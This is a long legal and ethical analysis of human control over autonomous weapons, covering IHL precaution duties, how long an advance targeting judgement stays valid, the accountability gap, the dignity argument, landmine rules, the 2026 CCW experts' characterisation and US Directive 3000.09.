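On Sari's reading, it is broadly right that IHL prescribes no particular form of control, but this doesn't leave engagement-level control to the commander's choice. If people could feasibly verify a target more reliably than the munition could, "everything feasible" requires them to do it, other things being equal. Sari allows for military needs, so a human check may not be feasible if it would take so long that the strike lost its value. Whether someone has to check the radar on the ridge therefore depends on the radio link, enemy jamming and the urgency of the strike.

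A government could try to avoid this requirement by buying munitions without a link and then saying that human checks were never feasible. The ICRC's answer is that a commander may have to use another available weapon, but this helps only if the armed forces own one. Sari cites the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp's view that states must develop the information-gathering capabilities their resources allow. On that view, the government's choice of equipment could itself breach its obligations. A provisional text from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) is stricter and would require users to be able to adjust or nullify a weapon's effects if necessary.

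### How large one attack can become

The law requires human judgement about each attack, but no rule sets a maximum area or duration for an attack. A government could therefore reduce the number of judgements required by calling a larger operation a single attack, which Roff and Moyes consider a serious danger. Autonomous weapons make the problem worse because they can strike widely scattered objects that match the same target profile.

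In an extreme case, a commander could send munitions to destroy radars anywhere in a country for a month and call the whole campaign one attack. The commander would have made the legal judgement the law requires while knowing almost nothing about where any strike would happen or who would be nearby. Roff and Moyes conclude that requiring autonomous weapons to comply with the law is not enough, because a government that defines "attack" this broadly can comply with very little human judgement.

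They would therefore require human control at the tactical level, where units carry out particular attacks. Orders from strategic or operational commanders would not be enough, and a weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) adds that a large operation might look acceptable as a whole even if some of its strikes would be unlawful. It doubts that weapons reviews could solve this, because reviewers would be applying legal tests that the weapon was helping to weaken.

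Existing law puts some limits on combining targets. Under Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol, a bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, or a similar concentration of civilians, as one objective. Shelling a whole district because it contains four radars would break this rule, but firing twelve munitions that each strike a single radar probably would not. The rule does not apply in an empty desert. Sari also cites the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general. The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful, and looked instead at who was targeted in specific incidents.

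The ICRC's interpretation counts every strike as a separate attack, which would prevent commanders from hiding an unlawful strike in a mission that is lawful as a whole. But a commander who counts the radar mission as twelve attacks knows no more about the radar on the ridge than one who counts it as a single attack, so Roff and Moyes's concern about information remains under either definition.

Their proposal also leaves open, to some extent, how far apart targets may be and how long an attack may last, as they acknowledge. Someone who accepts the whole proposal may still not know whether an attack lasting six hours over 400 square kilometres is too much for one human judgement to cover.

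### How long a judgement made in advance remains valid

Defenders of the wider controls can reply that a commander may judge the strikes in advance and set limits that keep the judgement valid. The legal scholar Marco Sassòli, whom Sari cites, accepts that planners can be far from an attack in time and place if they define its parameters and make sure the weapon has the information it needs to apply them. Some critics of autonomous weapons accept a version of this. Article 36 (2024) proposed treaty rules that would require users to understand what triggers the weapon, evaluate the context, and limit the duration and area of use.

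How strict the limits have to be depends on how quickly circumstances change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a commander has correctly judged that strikes at twelve sites would be lawful at the time of launch. At each site, changes that would make a strike unlawful, such as a family taking shelter beside the radar, occur at an average rate of one every ten hours. Each such change lasts for the rest of the mission.

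If changes at different sites are independent, the chance that every judgement still holds is e^(−0.1 × sites × hours). For one site after half an hour, this is e^(−0.05), or about 95%. The last column of the table is for the case where an operator with a recall link notices nine out of ten such changes in time and calls off the strike.

| Sites | Time since launch | Chance that every judgement still holds | Chance of no outdated strike with the recall link |
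|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 95% | over 99% |
| 1 | 6 hours | 55% | 95% |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 86% | 99% |
| 3 | 6 hours | 17% | 87% |
| 12 | 30 minutes | 55% | 94% |
| 12 | 2 hours | 9% | 80% |
| 12 | 6 hours | below 0.1% | 57% |

Area and time have the same effect on risk in this model. Twelve sites for half an hour are as risky as one site for six hours, because both are six "site-hours". Without a recall link, a commander who wants to be 95% sure that every judgement still holds can allow only about half a site-hour, which is roughly 31 minutes for one site or two and a half minutes for all twelve.

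The figure of below 0.1% is the chance that nothing has gone wrong at any of the twelve sites. It does not mean that nearly every strike would be unlawful. If the munitions struck all twelve sites after exactly six hours, on average between five and six strikes would be based on outdated judgements. If the strikes were spread evenly over the six hours, the average would be about three.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a column of refugees might pass several radars, or a ceasefire might make every strike unlawful at once. If all the changes happened together, there would be a 55% chance that all twelve judgements still held after six hours, the same as for one site, and a 45% chance that all twelve were wrong.

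The rate of change matters even more than the number of sites. If the sites were ships on an empty sea, where such changes occurred only 0.001 times per hour for each ship, there would be a 93% probability that all twelve judgements still held after six hours, even without a recall link. The calculation also understates the difficulty for the commander of the radar mission, because it assumes that someone has already assessed each site, which nobody can do for a mobile radar whose position is unknown.

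No rule sets the standard at 95%. Sari describes how much national standards for judging whether something is a lawful target vary. Norway requires that it be more likely than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Under Norway's test, a commander's judgement about one site in the example would stay valid for almost seven hours. Sari thinks the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake, which is sensible but gives planners no fixed time limit.

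Commanders can also renew their judgements. Brehm argued in 2017 that people must control every attack continuously, or at least at frequent, regular intervals, and must keep attacks small enough to notice changes and respond. In the example, someone could check each site every half hour and call off any strike that had become unlawful. No strike would rest on a judgement more than half an hour old, so each would have at least a 95% chance of still being lawful. However, this requires surveillance and a working communications link, and the power to stop a strike is part of engagement-level control.

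Wider controls can therefore secure lawful use only on some missions. Good planning may be enough for a short search over an empty sea. A planner who took these figures seriously would drastically shrink a six-hour mission over inhabited country, insist on a recall link or cancel it. Control of each attack is then one of the measures that good planning requires.

Sari points out that another option is to program the weapon to break off an attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This would avoid many difficult judgements about proportionality, but it would also make the weapon much less useful in battle. This approach works only if the weapon can detect the risk.

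Planners might instead remove civilians from the area, so that little there can change. In a 2019 note for Article 36, Brehm warns that this can gradually shift the burden of proof. Attackers are supposed to presume that people are civilians. Once a military has declared an area a danger zone, it may start to expect anyone still there to show that they are not a target. Someone too ill to leave, or who never heard the warning, would lose protection in practice despite doing nothing to forfeit it.

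### Control without an operator

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a definition of meaningful human control that does not require anyone to operate the weapon. It has two conditions, which Brehm quotes in the 2019 note:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** someone who designs the system or interacts with it must have a proper moral understanding to which its actions can be traced back.

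The "system" here includes people and organisations as well as the machine. A weapon could satisfy both conditions with nobody operating it, if its behaviour reliably reflected the relevant reasons and someone understood what it would do and why that mattered. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, however, might satisfy neither.

The radar munitions can track the planners' reasons for sparing a town or stopping at a set time, but not the reason to hold fire when a bus stops beside a radar. The mission as a whole could respond to that reason only if an operator had a link to recall the munitions. Without that link, the wider controls satisfy the tracking condition only where planners have good grounds to think that no such reason will arise.

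Weapons that recognise targets by their appearance are harder to assess. Sari discusses the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose manufacturer says it uses deep learning to learn what a type of target looks like. A version that searched for several types of vehicle would classify them by learned features of shape and texture, which stand in for the legal test of whether a vehicle is a military objective. How well the bomb tracked the planners' reasons would depend on how closely those features matched vehicles' legal status in the place where it was used.

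Tracing seems easier to satisfy because many people work on every mission, but if each of them understands only a part of it, nobody may understand the mission well enough for its results to be traced to them. The tester knows how often the munition mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, the intelligence officer knows how many civilian radars are in the area, and the commander may know neither. The campaign group Article 36 argued in a 2016 paper that information about the aim, the technology and the context must come together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement. Planners could meet this requirement by making the commander responsible for obtaining all three before launch.

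It also matters who has that understanding. A designer's understanding would satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, but Brehm argues that IHL gives particular weight to the reasons of those who plan or decide upon an attack, which means military commanders rather than sensor technicians and programmers. A weapon could therefore meet the tracing condition and still leave the commander unable to do what Article 57 requires.

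The two conditions leave open how reliably a weapon must respond to moral reasons and how much a commander must understand, so they do not settle the dispute by themselves. But they are a better test of the wider controls than the number of reviews and procedures, because applying them means asking what the whole system would do when the bus stops beside the radar.

### The accountability gap

If an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody expected, a court may be unable to convict anyone. Critics call this the accountability gap. If they are right, wider controls might make the weapon safe in most cases but still fail to ensure human responsibility.

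In 2016 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that a duty to keep meaningful human control would avoid the accountability gap. Crootof disagrees, because an operator may make an informed decision to launch a well-tested and largely predictable weapon that then unexpectedly causes a serious violation. It would be clear who was nominally in control, but no one would be criminally liable under international law, because no one acted wilfully.

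Crootof's example involves control over the launch, so a supporter of engagement-level control could reply that a person who approved the particular strike would be easier to hold responsible. That person would be easier to identify, but an honest mistake would still not be a crime. The Patriot crew that fired on the British Tornado approved that particular strike, believing they were shooting at a missile.

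Approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. If an operator has four seconds to decide and the screen marks the target as hostile, the designers and commanders who set those conditions may be more at fault. Crootof warns that someone who merely rubber-stamps the machine's choices is likely to become a legal and moral scapegoat. Brehm argues that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they could not properly understand or control.

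Roff and Moyes think much of the confusion comes from treating autonomous weapons as agents rather than tools. If the weapons are tools, like rifles, investigators can ask the usual questions about the person who used them, such as what that person knew and what orders they gave. Existing rules on direct orders then apply. If those rules are not enough, Roff and Moyes suggest refining the duties of commanders and operators through ideas such as recklessness, dereliction of duty and strict liability (liability without proof of fault). Roff has also compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. The animals' handlers could be answerable for failing to train them properly.

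Calling the weapon a tool makes clear whom to investigate, but that person may have committed no crime. Liability for recklessness would cover more cases. In the invented example, a commander who launched twelve munitions for six hours could foresee that about three strikes would rest on outdated judgements, though not which ones. Launching them anyway over a populated area looks much more blameworthy than launching a weapon that malfunctions unforeseeably. But Roff and Moyes write that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities.

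Crootof would leave the criminal standard unchanged and create "war torts", a system under which states would be liable for serious violations of IHL by their autonomous weapons. Victims could receive compensation even if no individual had committed a crime, and the prospect of paying it would encourage governments to buy safer weapons. But the system would not satisfy people who think a person should answer personally for a wrongful death, and it would depend on states agreeing to pay.

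The accountability gap is therefore a weaker argument for control of each attack than it first appears. The gap can exist with or without an operator, and compensation could reduce it in both cases. Wider controls need to provide a named person with enough knowledge and authority to be fairly blamed for a bad decision, and enough records to establish whether the decision was bad. An operator who can really examine and stop each strike is such a person, and a commander who sets narrow limits on a well-understood weapon can be one too.

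### Control as a means and as something owed to people

Most of these arguments treat human control as a means of preventing unlawful strikes and finding out who was responsible. If something else does this better, there is no reason to insist on human control. Crootof takes this view, arguing that any definition of meaningful human control should at least respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that states should reject a definition that puts control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians. In Crootof's example, a commander chooses between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a human pilot. The pilot may have more control, but the munition will often be safer for both sides.

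Others think that human control is owed to the people a weapon targets. Brehm's 2019 note separates the worry that a weapon will target the wrong people from the objection that it will target people in the wrong way, whatever the results. On this second view, someone who decides to kill another person must have reasons and understand what the act means. A soldier can also decide to spare an enemy they could lawfully kill. A weapon that matches people to a profile treats them as data in a process that others completed earlier, and nobody considers the person it is about to kill.

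The two views lead to different conclusions about a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill eight civilians in a thousand strikes, while the same weapon with a human approving each strike would kill twelve, because the delay gives civilians time to wander into the area. If control is a means, the approval step should be removed. If control is owed to those targeted, there is a reason to keep it, but its defenders have to explain why that reason outweighs the lives of four more civilians. They could say that some ways of killing are wrong even when they save lives overall, though the civilians' families might reasonably answer that the civilians were owed protection too.

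The view that control is owed to people applies most strongly to weapons that target them directly. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a specific ban on such weapons. The ICRC's position paper would also prohibit them, but would allow other autonomous weapons under strict limits. A missile or an uncrewed radar has no dignity to respect. But a radar may have a crew, and the explosion kills them whether the target profile describes people or radar emissions. A ban on targeting people would therefore protect only some of the people autonomous weapons might kill.

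IHL gives this view limited support because it allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants as members of a category, without showing that each of them poses a threat. Human rights law, which governs most policing, is much stricter and requires force to be justified against each individual. Brehm concluded in a 2017 study that this requirement leaves extremely little room for autonomous weapons, and that a person must be continuously and actively involved in every use of force outside the conduct of hostilities.

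Wider controls can reduce the number of people a weapon wrongly kills and ensure that someone answers for the decision to use it. But planners, reviewers and commanders finish their work before anyone knows whom the weapon will kill, so they cannot consider those people individually. Someone who believes that people are owed this consideration will therefore reject wider controls as a replacement for control of each attack, even if the weapon never makes a mistake.

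## Whether autonomous weapons need a different kind of control

Armies have long used weapons that kill people nobody has looked at. An artillery crew that shells an enemy trench, for example, does not consider each person in it. States regulate most of these weapons through the general rules on targeting, so anyone who wants a separate standard of control for autonomous weapons has to show that autonomous weapons do something different, or that they do the same thing on such a large scale that the general rules stop working.

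The view that ordinary control is enough for autonomous weapons can be called the sameness thesis, and the view that they need something more can be called the difference thesis. Its supporters have several separate reasons, and some of the features they object to also exist in older weapons.

### The sameness thesis

The view that autonomous weapons need the same kind of control as other weapons rests on three claims: people lose physical control of every weapon once they release it, the software in an autonomous weapon carries out decisions that people made earlier, and international humanitarian law binds attackers whatever technology they use.

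Heather Roff, who developed the idea of meaningful human control with Richard Moyes, defends the claim about release in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Roff argues that nobody has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon in flight, from slings to nuclear weapons, and that people control force through processes, rules and institutions. American doctrine, for example, distinguishes positive control, which ensures that forces carry out authorised orders, from negative control, which prevents unauthorised use. A commander can have both without touching the weapon. Roff thinks it illogical to prefer an unguided bomb to a more accurate weapon just because a person pressed a button, but also warns against assuming that arguments for precision-guided weapons apply to autonomous ones. Roff considers the hard question to be which tasks people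 may delegate.

The legal scholar Tim McFarland gives the fullest statement of the claim about software in "Autonomous control is human control", on the ICRC's blog. An autonomous weapon's control system is a computer running software that people wrote, so people defined the process by which the weapon chooses and attacks targets, even if a person would have gone about it differently. The weapon therefore takes no control away from anyone, because people exercise control through that system. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon instead of an ordinary one is choosing a decision process that people defined earlier over a decision that someone makes "live" during the attack.

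McFarland argues that attackers may rely on autonomous target selection only as far as they can show that it will satisfy the law, as with any other feature of a weapon. Software alone may be enough in some circumstances, but the law may require a lot of direct human involvement in others.

This argument is right about responsibility, since nobody can excuse a strike by claiming that the machine decided on it, but it is weaker on control. In the radar mission, engineers wrote the matching routine and the commander ordered the launch, but none of them knew about the radar on the ridge. Similarly, a parliament that passes a speed limit does not decide that a particular driver was speeding. McFarland accepts a version of this point, writing that operators may make only broader, "more policy-like" decisions, which the software then applies to individual targets. According to a transcript of the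 United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Cameroon's delegate went further in Geneva on 31 August 2026, arguing that human design and programming do not by themselves establish meaningful human control at the moment a weapon uses force.

It is also true that general IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but they may still need special rules. General IHL applies to landmines too, and states still agreed on special rules for them.

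### Who fixes the target, the time and the place

In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that autonomous weapons go beyond drones because they can select targets unknown at launch and can roam without regard to time, place or human oversight. Some of these differences matter less than others.

The timing of a strike is a poor way to distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons. At the August talks the Chair suggested that a weapon should fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon only if people had determined both its target and "the moment of engagement". Britain replied that nobody determines the precise moment for mines, loitering munitions or even precision-guided munitions. Singapore made the same point about missiles and torpedoes, because their targets move. The location of a strike has the same problem, since a missile that follows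 a ship hits it wherever the ship has gone.

The particular target is a better candidate for what sets autonomous weapons apart. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari's article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks. Attackers have to gather information about the object, assess how reliable that information is, determine the object's legal status, and confirm that the object they are about to hit is the one they classified, which Sari calls individuation. With the Harpy, people determine beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, but the munition gathers the information, assesses the match and individuates the radar.

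Weapons that search for their own targets differ in kind from weapons that people aim at a chosen object or place. The difference shows when the person who orders a strike is asked which object the weapon will hit. An artillery officer can answer that it is the command post at the crossroads. The officer may be wrong, but someone could have checked. For the mobile radars, the commander of the radar mission can only answer "whichever ones the munitions find". If nobody knows where those radars are, checking the existing intelligence more carefully would not produce a better answer.

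But the difference is not new. Someone who lays a landmine does not know who will set it off. In 1943 the German navy introduced a torpedo that homed on the noise of ships' propellers. A submarine crew fired it at a particular ship, but it could turn towards another source of noise, including the submarine itself, so crews had orders to dive deep or go silent after firing.

### Behaviour that is hard to predict

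Gunners can usually say how far a shell is likely to stray from its aim point, even though they cannot predict exactly where it will land. If half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point, then under a standard model of scatter about 94% land within 100 metres and 99.8% within 150 metres. The gunner can therefore draw a circle on the map and look for houses inside it.

A munition that misidentifies its target makes a different sort of error from one that misses its aim point. It may fly perfectly and still hit a civilian radar 15 kilometres from the nearest military one. To foresee that, planners need to know what else in the search area resembles the target, which a circle around an aim point doesn't show. The difference is still one of degree, because a munition with a fixed signature library searching an empty desert may be more predictable than an old howitzer firing near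 a village.

Learning makes autonomous weapons harder to control. O'Connell calls AI the distinctive feature of these weapons and argues that a learning algorithm can override limits in the original program. However, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon that finds unknown targets without AI, by comparing signals with a stored list. Whether learning can override a limit depends on the design. Engineers can protect a map boundary from changes through learning far more easily than they can protect target recognition.

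A reader of McFarland's post asked how programmers could control a weapon that kept learning. McFarland replied that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and test the learning software like any other program, so that whatever it learned stayed lawful. McFarland left open whether developers would have to anticipate every change or only keep the weapon's behaviour within acceptable limits, and whether lawyers would have to review each significant new behaviour or the learning process itself.

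Planners have no reliable error rate for a munition whose way of recognising targets has changed since its last test. This comes close to making such a munition different in kind from other weapons, but the objection applies only to weapons that learn in the field, which most of the autonomous weapons in this debate do not need to do.

### One order and many engagements

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this was probably the first time that autonomous drones killed people. Sari discusses a possible earlier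 case from March 2020, when, according to a UN panel, forces in Libya used Turkish Kargu-2 munitions with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari notes that the panel's account does not establish how much of the targeting process the munitions carried out.

It is not new for one order to lead to many engagements. A battery commander can order a hundred shells with one command, and a minefield can contain thousands of mines. Kokhanovskyy's description makes the Bakhmut attack sound like an artillery barrage. If the people who launched the drones had established that only enemy soldiers were in that field, they had made a judgement about everyone there, and the AI only helped the drones hit them. If they had not, they were relying on the AI to tell soldiers from civilians, and the number of drones multiplied any mistakes it made.

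Copies of the same software can also make the same mistake. Suppose each of twelve munitions has a 2% chance of choosing a wrong target. If their errors are independent, there is about a 22% chance of at least one wrong strike, and almost no chance that all twelve go wrong. If every error comes from one shared fault, there is a 2% chance that all twelve go wrong together. The average number of wrong strikes is 0.24 in both cases, but the worst outcome is far more likely in the second. A faulty batch of shells can also fail together, so autonomous weapons differ from shells only in degree in this respect, although the difference is large when an army sends out hundreds of identical weapons.

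### The dignity argument

Critics also argue that a weapon wrongs people when it kills them for matching a target profile. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes attacks in which algorithms sort sensor data by such profiles, so the system represents the people it kills as patterns of heat, shape or movement.

Even if a target profile matched only enemy soldiers whom the law allows the attacker to kill, and never anyone wounded or surrendering, one could still object that nobody decided to kill this particular person. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, quoted in a Geneva Academy briefing, writes that when a lethal decision is purely automatic, the only human directly identifiable as the cause of death is the victim. The same is true when someone steps on a mine.

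The soldiers in the trench are a difficulty for this argument, since the gunner did not weigh their lives individually either. A defender can reply that an observer at least made a crude judgement that the people in that trench were the enemy, whereas a weapon that searches by profile may kill someone about whom nobody has made any judgement. That distinction is real, but it is less clear how much it matters morally, because the soldier in the trench had no more chance of mercy than a soldier whom a drone finds in a field. Roff adds that just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight, does not require attackers to be physically close to those they kill, but concedes that closeness in time is open to argument.

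McFarland suggests that, if the dignity argument succeeds, states could recognise a minimum level of human involvement as a separate requirement rather than a condition of control. More control over outcomes would not answer the objection, because even a commander who could predict every death exactly would still be killing people because they fit a profile. The argument therefore identifies a difference in kind between autonomous weapons and weapons that people aim, but only if one accepts its moral premise, which IHL does little to support.

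The UN and the ICRC appealed to a similar intuition in August 2026, when they called for urgent rules and warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

### Six weapons compared

The table compares typical versions of six weapons.

| Weapon | Who fixes the target | How long the decision must hold | Can anyone recall it? | Can people foresee its effects? |
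|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | The crew or an observer, by choosing a place | Usually a minute or two at most | No | Mostly, since it lands near the aim point |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Whoever drives over it | Days to decades | No, though soldiers can clear it | The place and the blast, but not the victim |
| Homing torpedo | The crew, though it may home on another ship | Minutes | Only if it has a guidance wire or similar link | Mostly, if few other ships are near |
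| Ship defence gun | The crew sets the criteria and the gun picks each object | As long as the gun is on, often hours | The crew can switch it off | Mostly at sea, less so in crowded airspace |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | People choose the class and the munition finds the radar | Up to six hours in the radar mission | Only with a working link | The kind of object, but not the place, the time or who is nearby |
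| Munition that learns in the field | People choose the class, but what the munition accepts as a member can change | The whole mission, with test results that may be out of date | Only with a working link | Possibly not even the kind of object |

The anti-vehicle mine is the hardest case for both theses. It is too old and simple to fit a difference thesis based on new technology. A sameness thesis based on the shell doesn't account for how long the mine keeps selecting victims. The person who lays it also knows less about its eventual victim than the commander of the radar mission knows about the munitions' targets.

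Recall is not essential to control in itself. Nobody can call back a shell, but it lands before much can change. A ship defence gun picks its own targets, yet it can still be under fairly good control because a crew is watching it and few civilians are usually near.

Sari distinguishes mines from autonomous weapons because a mine does not compare possible targets and only reacts when something triggers it. This distinction fits pressure-plate mines but fits newer designs less well. Russia's PTKM-1R detects approaching vehicles by sound and ground vibration, then launches a warhead that uses its own sensors to strike from above. The PTKM-1R waits in one place while a Harpy searches, but both attack whatever matches a stored description.

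### What the rules on mines show

Since at least 1907, states have had rules for weapons that go off without a person triggering them. That year's Hague Convention on naval mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. It also banned torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing their target. These rules limited how long a weapon could remain dangerous after people lost control of it, but did not require anyone to approve each explosion.

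The CCW's Amended Protocol II of 1996 takes a similar approach on land. Armed forces must record where they lay mines and clear them after the fighting ends. If they lay anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded areas, at least 90% of the mines must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. The rules for anti-vehicle mines are looser.

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 goes further by banning mines set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, but not similar devices that a soldier detonates remotely. The explosive and the fragments can be identical, so legality depends on whether a soldier or the victim sets the weapon off. This is good evidence that states can treat the absence of a human decision about the particular victim as legally important.

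The landmine ban is weaker evidence about states' reasons. Campaigners won support for it mainly by showing that mines went on killing and maiming civilians for decades, which a munition that destroys itself after six hours would not do. The ban is also not universal, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the convention. In the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, states even counted sensors in a weapon's favour, exempting certain munitions with fewer than ten explosive submunitions partly because each submunition can detect and engage a single target.

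The history therefore suggests that general IHL is sometimes not enough and special rules are needed. But it does not show that a person needs to approve each strike by every weapon that finds its own target. States have more often limited where and for how long such weapons operate, and required users to deal with any left over.

### The characterisation of September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that discusses autonomous weapons and adopts its reports by consensus, had to decide which weapons its proposed rules would cover. Paragraph 25 of the report it adopted on 4 September 2026 contains a working "characterization". Sari quotes its main sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. The characterization covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combination is "capable of" identifying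 a target, selecting it and engaging it in a way that kills, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) had called the draft definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

The test is what a system can do, regardless of its original purpose or primary function. The Chair put this on record as the experts' understanding of the paragraph before they adopted the report, according to a United Nations transcript. China had wanted to include only systems designed primarily to kill people. The Chair answered with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers found extremely effective against tanks.

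On this test the Phalanx appears to be a lethal autonomous weapon system, since it can pick out and fire at an approaching aircraft with a pilot inside. Britain argued in 2018 that the Phalanx can detect targets but does not select them by its own reasoning. In August 2026 Czechia asked the experts not to include air and missile defences automatically. Inclusion does not make a weapon unlawful, however, and France pointed out that weapons outside the characterisation must still comply with IHL.

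A definition based on capability alone would cover many missiles, so in March 2026 negotiators added a sentence excluding systems when the people responsible for the attack choose the specific targets. The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), had already provided that a system could still count as autonomous if a person had set the parameters of its targets.

In the Chair's account, the exception covers a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. It does not apply if they have chosen only a category or class and the system determines which members to engage. In the radar mission, four munitions that planners send to destroy four fixed radars at known positions would be outside the characterisation, while eight identical munitions searching for mobile radars would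 be inside it. So although the paragraph starts from what a weapon can do, the exception depends on how people use it in a particular attack.

Bangladesh, Panama and several other states preferred "group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine every member of the group. The Chair refused because the word "group" would then add nothing. The drawback is that an officer could designate a column of thirty vehicles without noticing that one is an ambulance, and the column would still be a particular formation that personnel have identified. The munitions that attack it could then fall outside the characterisation, even though nobody has examined every vehicle. The law would still protect the ambulance, but any special rules for autonomous weapons might not protect it.

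The proposal about the moment of engagement came from a related concern. Ireland warned that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels, and Pakistan wanted to cover weapons that people release against chosen targets over an extended period. Turkey objected that the Chair's wording would also cover fire-and-forget missiles. Britain and Brazil preferred the word "circumstances" of engagement, which is closer to what matters. The understanding the Chair recorded before adoption does not specify how recently people must have identified a group.

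### Sari's criticisms

Sari calls paragraph 25 a mixed success, partly because it describes components as "operating together", where the earlier wording was "functionally integrated". The new wording might cover a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The earlier wording would have excluded the station because the battery can fire without it. The Chair said the two phrases meant the same, but Sari doubts this because components can work together without anyone having designed them as parts of one weapon.

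The difference matters most in a network. One drone may detect a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and the nearest launcher may fire. A minute later, a different drone and launcher may do the same jobs. Under paragraph 25, the autonomous weapon system is whatever combination is operating at the time, so it may be impossible to list its parts in advance.

Sari's other criticism is that the word "capable" widens the scope further. Taken literally, it might make a surveillance sensor part of a weapon system because the sensor could feed information to one. A state might then have to give the sensor a legal weapons review, although it is not a weapon. Sari does not necessarily consider this a flaw, but finds it unclear whether the experts intended it. A broad scope has the advantage of stopping a government from avoiding the rules by separating the sensor, the software and the warhead.

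Before the final session, Sari had also advised the experts to drop the word "identify", arguing that people and machines share the work of both identifying and selecting targets, but the experts kept it. With three functions on the list, a government could argue that its people had performed one of them by writing the target profile. The Chair explained that choosing a class of targets is not enough to take a system outside the characterisation, which largely rules out that argument. The experts also kept an exception of the kind Sari had recommended, which depends on whether a person chooses the specific target.

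### A judgement about everything the weapon might find

The sound argument for a different kind of control is that when people send a weapon to search for a kind of object, nobody has judged the particular object it will hit. Unpredictability and large numbers of engagements make this more dangerous, but they are mostly matters of degree. The dignity argument may justify a ban on targeting people, but it depends on a disputed moral premise.

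This version of the thesis does not depend on AI, and it applies to mines as much as to drones. It also changes what a commander has to control. Before an aimed strike, the commander needs a sound judgement about one target and its surroundings, but before a search, that judgement must cover everything the weapon might find and attack for as long as it is searching. McFarland could accept all of this as a careful application of existing law, so the practical disagreement is over whether states should write the necessary limits into special rules, as they did for mines, or trust each commander to work them out.

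If a weapon has yet to find an object when it is launched, nobody can confirm beforehand what that object is. Sari sees three ways to deal with this: the weapon can hand the decision back to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack. Sari considers handing the decision back "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack. That is true for a ship with ten seconds to stop a missile, but a munition that has been circling for four hours can often wait another minute for an operator to look at a block of flats, provided the link works. If the weapon makes the assessment itself, Sari requires that the operator be able to anticipate how it will do so and account afterwards for how it did. A munition that has changed how it recognises targets since it was last tested would be unlikely to meet that condition.

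## The United States standard and the dispute over "any lawful use"

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive binds the Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". This standard is in both the Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and the current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). One official called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

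In 2026 the department told its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the department use them in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the law to be the only limit on its use of the models, while Anthropic wanted a specific limit on how weapons select and strike targets.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

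The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association criticized the revision for not clearing up the ambiguities of the 2012 text.

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, although some American officers have believed it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that department policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong".

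Before approving a new weapon for development, senior officials must verify that its design allows appropriate judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The standard therefore allows people to exercise at least some of that judgement while planning. The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for more input.

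In the radar mission, a munition would have to stop searching if it had found nothing after six hours. If it found a radar beside a block of flats in the fourth hour, it would still be within its time and area limits. The officials must also check that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to anything that is not a target. They might insist on a recall link for that reason, but the directive does not require one.

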